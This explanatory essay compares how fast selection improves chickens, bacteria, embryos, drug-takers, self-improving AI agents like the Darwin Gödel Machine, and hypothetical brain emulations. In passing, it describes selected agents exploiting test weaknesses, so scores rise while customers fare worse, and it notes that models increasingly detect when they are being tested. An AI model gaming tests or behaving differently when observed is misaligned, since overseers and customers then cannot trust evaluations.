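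Some abilities improved more than others. Methylphenidate raised recall by 0.43 standard deviations and sustained attention by 0.42. *Pills or Push-Ups?* cites a 2010 analysis that estimated a much larger effect for methylphenidate, 1.4. *The Efficacy of Modafinil as a Cognitive Enhancer* (2019) found an effect of about 0.1 across 19 single-dose trials, close to the later result.

The tests may hide some of the benefit. Researchers who had reviewed modafinil trials argued in PsyPost (2015) that healthy people do so well on many simple tests that they have little room to improve. Developers have the same problem with a saturated benchmark. But Roberts and colleagues used the hardest level when a test had several, and the average effect was still small.

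These drugs have a limited effect because they adjust chemical signals in a brain that already works. Raising a signal may help up to a point, but a larger dose can do nothing or make performance worse, and the best dose can differ between abilities. The effect also ends when the body clears the drug, and a child doesn't inherit the improvement. Chemists may find better drugs, but the gains from taking the present ones don't accumulate, even over ten years. The advantage is that a person can usually stop taking them, although *Pharmacological cognitive enhancement* noted in 2014 that nobody had yet studied the long-term use of modafinil or methylphenidate as enhancers.

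With software, a developer can save a helpful change, and every later version starts with it.

### How long a round takes for AI

Population-based training can compare runs every 15 to 40 minutes. The Darwin Gödel Machine completed 80 rounds in about two weeks, so each round took about four hours, slightly longer than a generation of Lenski's bacteria. A round takes a day or more if each agent has to finish a day-long task, and weeks if it depends on how users feel after using the system for some time.

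The Darwin Gödel Machine's best score rose by 30 points in two weeks. If its first altered copies had differed with a standard deviation of 3 points, as in the running example, the rise would be ten standard deviations. Broilers took about sixteen years to improve by as many standard deviations. The assumed spread could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, and some of the gain was probably luck, but neither would explain the difference between two weeks and sixteen years.

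| | Time per cycle | Gain in starting standard deviations | Can anyone undo it? | Do gains accumulate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broilers, 1957–2005 | About a year | About 0.6 a year | Only if someone kept the old strain | Yes |
| Lenski's bacteria | 3.6 hours | Almost no starting variation | Yes, from frozen samples | Yes, ever more slowly |
| Embryo selection for IQ, best of ten | About 30 years | 0.2 to 0.5 per generation | No | Only if later generations also select |
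| Modafinil or methylphenidate | A few hours | 0.1 to 0.2 while it lasts | It wears off | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | About 4 hours | About 10 in two weeks, with the assumed spread | Yes, from the archive | Yes, until the test or the variation runs out |

Costs vary as widely as the times. A pill costs a few dollars, and an IVF cycle in the United States usually costs more than $10,000. The searches for better agents described earlier cost from about $100 to more than $20,000, but a developer who pays for one improved agent can copy it for every customer, while an embryo test helps at most one child.

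A yearly rate would be meaningless for the Darwin Gödel Machine. An agent that already passes half of its tasks can gain at most 50 points, or about 17 standard deviations of 3 points each. In the running example, when children averaged 2 points worse than their parent, the gain was roughly 0.4 standard deviations per round. At that rate, the agent would reach 100% after about 42 rounds, or a week if each round takes four hours. The developer would then need a harder test, which can take much longer to write.

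### What holds the pace back

Compute limits how many copies a developer can test at once. More machines can raise that limit, but they can't speed up rounds that must run in sequence because each depends on the last. If each round uses a task that takes a day, a developer can run at most 365 rounds a year unless the agent runs faster.

Useful variation can run out even when testing is fast. The bacteria numbered in the billions and still took decades to improve by 70%. Language models tend to produce near-duplicates, and testing those faster helps little.

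Safety review also limits the pace. If checking a version properly takes two weeks, a company can release at most 26 fully checked versions a year in one line of development, even if it finds a better version every day. It could run many rounds of selection between reviews, but each review would then cover a larger change, including more drift in traits that nobody selected for.

The delay is hardest to shorten when the outcome being selected for takes months to appear. Examples include whether a tutor's students remember a subject the next term and whether a company can still maintain code that an agent wrote.

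### One hour to copy, three months to judge

Suppose a company sells an agent that advises small businesses, and wants as many customers as possible to be better off three months later. Editing and copying the agent takes an hour, but the company must wait three months, or about 2,190 hours, to measure the result. The hour is less than 0.05% of the cycle. The company can complete four rounds a year, so it would save four hours a year if editing and copying were instantaneous.

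The company tries 20 variants at a time, each with a separate group of 200 customers. About half the customers are better off, and the variants' true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. As in the earlier calculation, the winner's true success rate is about 3.6 points above the average variant's. Four rounds a year would gain about 14 points, if each new batch varies as much as the last and is on average as good as its parent.

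If the company spent more to test 400 variants on 80,000 customers per round, the gain would rise to 5.8 points a round, or 23 a year. If it could instead halve the wait and keep the original 20 variants, it would gain more, 29 points a year.

It could also start a new batch every week instead of every three months. After the first three months, results would arrive weekly, but they would be for variants started three months earlier. A single lineage would still complete only four rounds a year, because nobody can choose a parent by its long-term results before those results exist.

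One alternative is to select on a faster criterion. Suppose a test of 1,000 tasks takes a week, has a reliability of 0.78, and its true scores correlate at 0.4 with customers' success. Selecting on it would raise customers' success by about 2 points a week. Thirteen weekly rounds would gain 26 points in the time that one slow round gains 3.6. Even a correlation of 0.06 would be enough to match the slow method.

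This works only as long as the correlation lasts. If selection favors agents that exploit the test's weaknesses and the correlation halves after each round, the weekly gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and never add up to more than 4 points. If the correlation turns negative, further rounds make customers worse off while the test scores keep rising. The company can't tell which is happening until the first customers have used the agent for three months. So it makes sense to give some customers an early winner, continue with the fast test for a few weeks, and then slow down until those customers' results show whether the test still works.

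Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders used to wait until a bull's daughters had grown up and produced milk before breeding widely from him. From about 2009, they could estimate a calf's breeding value from its DNA instead. *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals in US Holstein dairy cattle as a result of genomic selection* (García-Ruiz et al., 2016) found that the average age of bulls when their selected sons were born fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Genetic gain per year rose by 50% to 100% for milk, fat and protein yield, and three- to fourfold for some traits with low heritability.

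Estimates from DNA are less accurate than records from many daughters, but the shorter breeding cycle more than made up for the lost accuracy. Breeders also kept measuring cows' milk and updating their estimates. Developers who select on a quick test instead of a slow outcome can expect a similar benefit only if they keep measuring the slow outcome too.

### The older argument about copyable minds

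People made the case for fast selection on software before there were language models worth selecting. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers emulations, which are hypothetical programs that copy a particular human brain closely enough to do the same jobs. An employer could save an emulation's state when it was rested and concentrating well, start a copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold, but the gain would happen only once.

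Repeated selection would improve emulations further. An experimenter could teach thousands or millions of copies of one emulation by different methods, test them, build the next generation from the best performers and delete the rest. The experimenter could also alter the software to imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, so finding useful ones would mean discarding many failures. He uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations that accept deletion for a shared aim, and argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that wanted to survive.

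Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what an economy of brain emulations might look like. Hanson assumes that emulations are easy to copy but, at first, too poorly understood to redesign much. Selection would therefore act mostly on whose brain gets copied, and most emulations would descend from a small number of exceptionally productive people. In his Overcoming Bias post *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he argues that digital minds would also face much stronger selection pressure than people do now. If copies can multiply faster than the economy grows, their wages would fall to the cost of running them, and those that couldn't earn that much would disappear.

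*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) is mainly about what people would owe to digital minds, but its argument starts from the same facts about copying. Population changes that take people centuries could happen within a fraction of a lifetime, and an owner could immediately replace a deleted mind with a fully grown copy of the newest edition. Shulman and Bostrom also think digital minds could run at least thousands of times as fast as human brains.

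Speed matters so much to this argument because fast hardware can run successive rounds of selection instead of parallel tests. Shulman and Bostrom cite Hanson's estimate that, up to speeds well above human, running an emulation twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware. The same machines could then run 1,000 copies at human speed through one three-month trial, or ten copies at 100 times human speed through 100 such trials in a row. With perfect measurement, the best of 1,000 is 3.2 standard deviations above average. A hundred rounds of choosing the best of ten could gain up to 154 standard deviations, if each round produced as much new variation as the last. The real figure would be far lower, but successive rounds would still have a large advantage.

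The argument depends on the assumptions that copying is exact and takes few resources, that some edits improve a mind without damaging the rest of it, and that tests identify the better copies. Current AI systems are not emulations, so experiments on them provide only indirect evidence about these assumptions.

The evidence is strongest for copying, since developers already duplicate and restore models exactly. It is mixed for editing. Language models can repair agents' code, and some of those repairs also help agents that run on other models. This resembles Shulman's suggestion that some improvements would carry over to unrelated emulations. Changes to weights are less predictable. For example, small models trained with evolution strategies lost unrelated skills. Nobody has shown that similar edits would work on an emulated brain.

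Measurement is the weakest part. Shulman assumes that testing the copies' performance would give clear results, and suggests checking their loyalty with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. In practice, top-scoring agents have proved no better than their ancestor, and models increasingly detect when someone is testing them. If the tests miss a flaw in a saved state, all of its copies will have that flaw, even if there are a million of them.

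Also, running an emulation faster shortens only the tests that take place inside the computer. An emulation at 1,000 times human speed could study for three subjective months in about two hours and then sit an exam, but finding out whether its customers are better off three months later would still take three months.

The comparison with breeding also leaves out the possible harm of discarding millions of failed copies. Discarding them would take almost no computing, but the harm could be serious if digital minds have interests that matter morally, as Shulman and Bostrom think they could.
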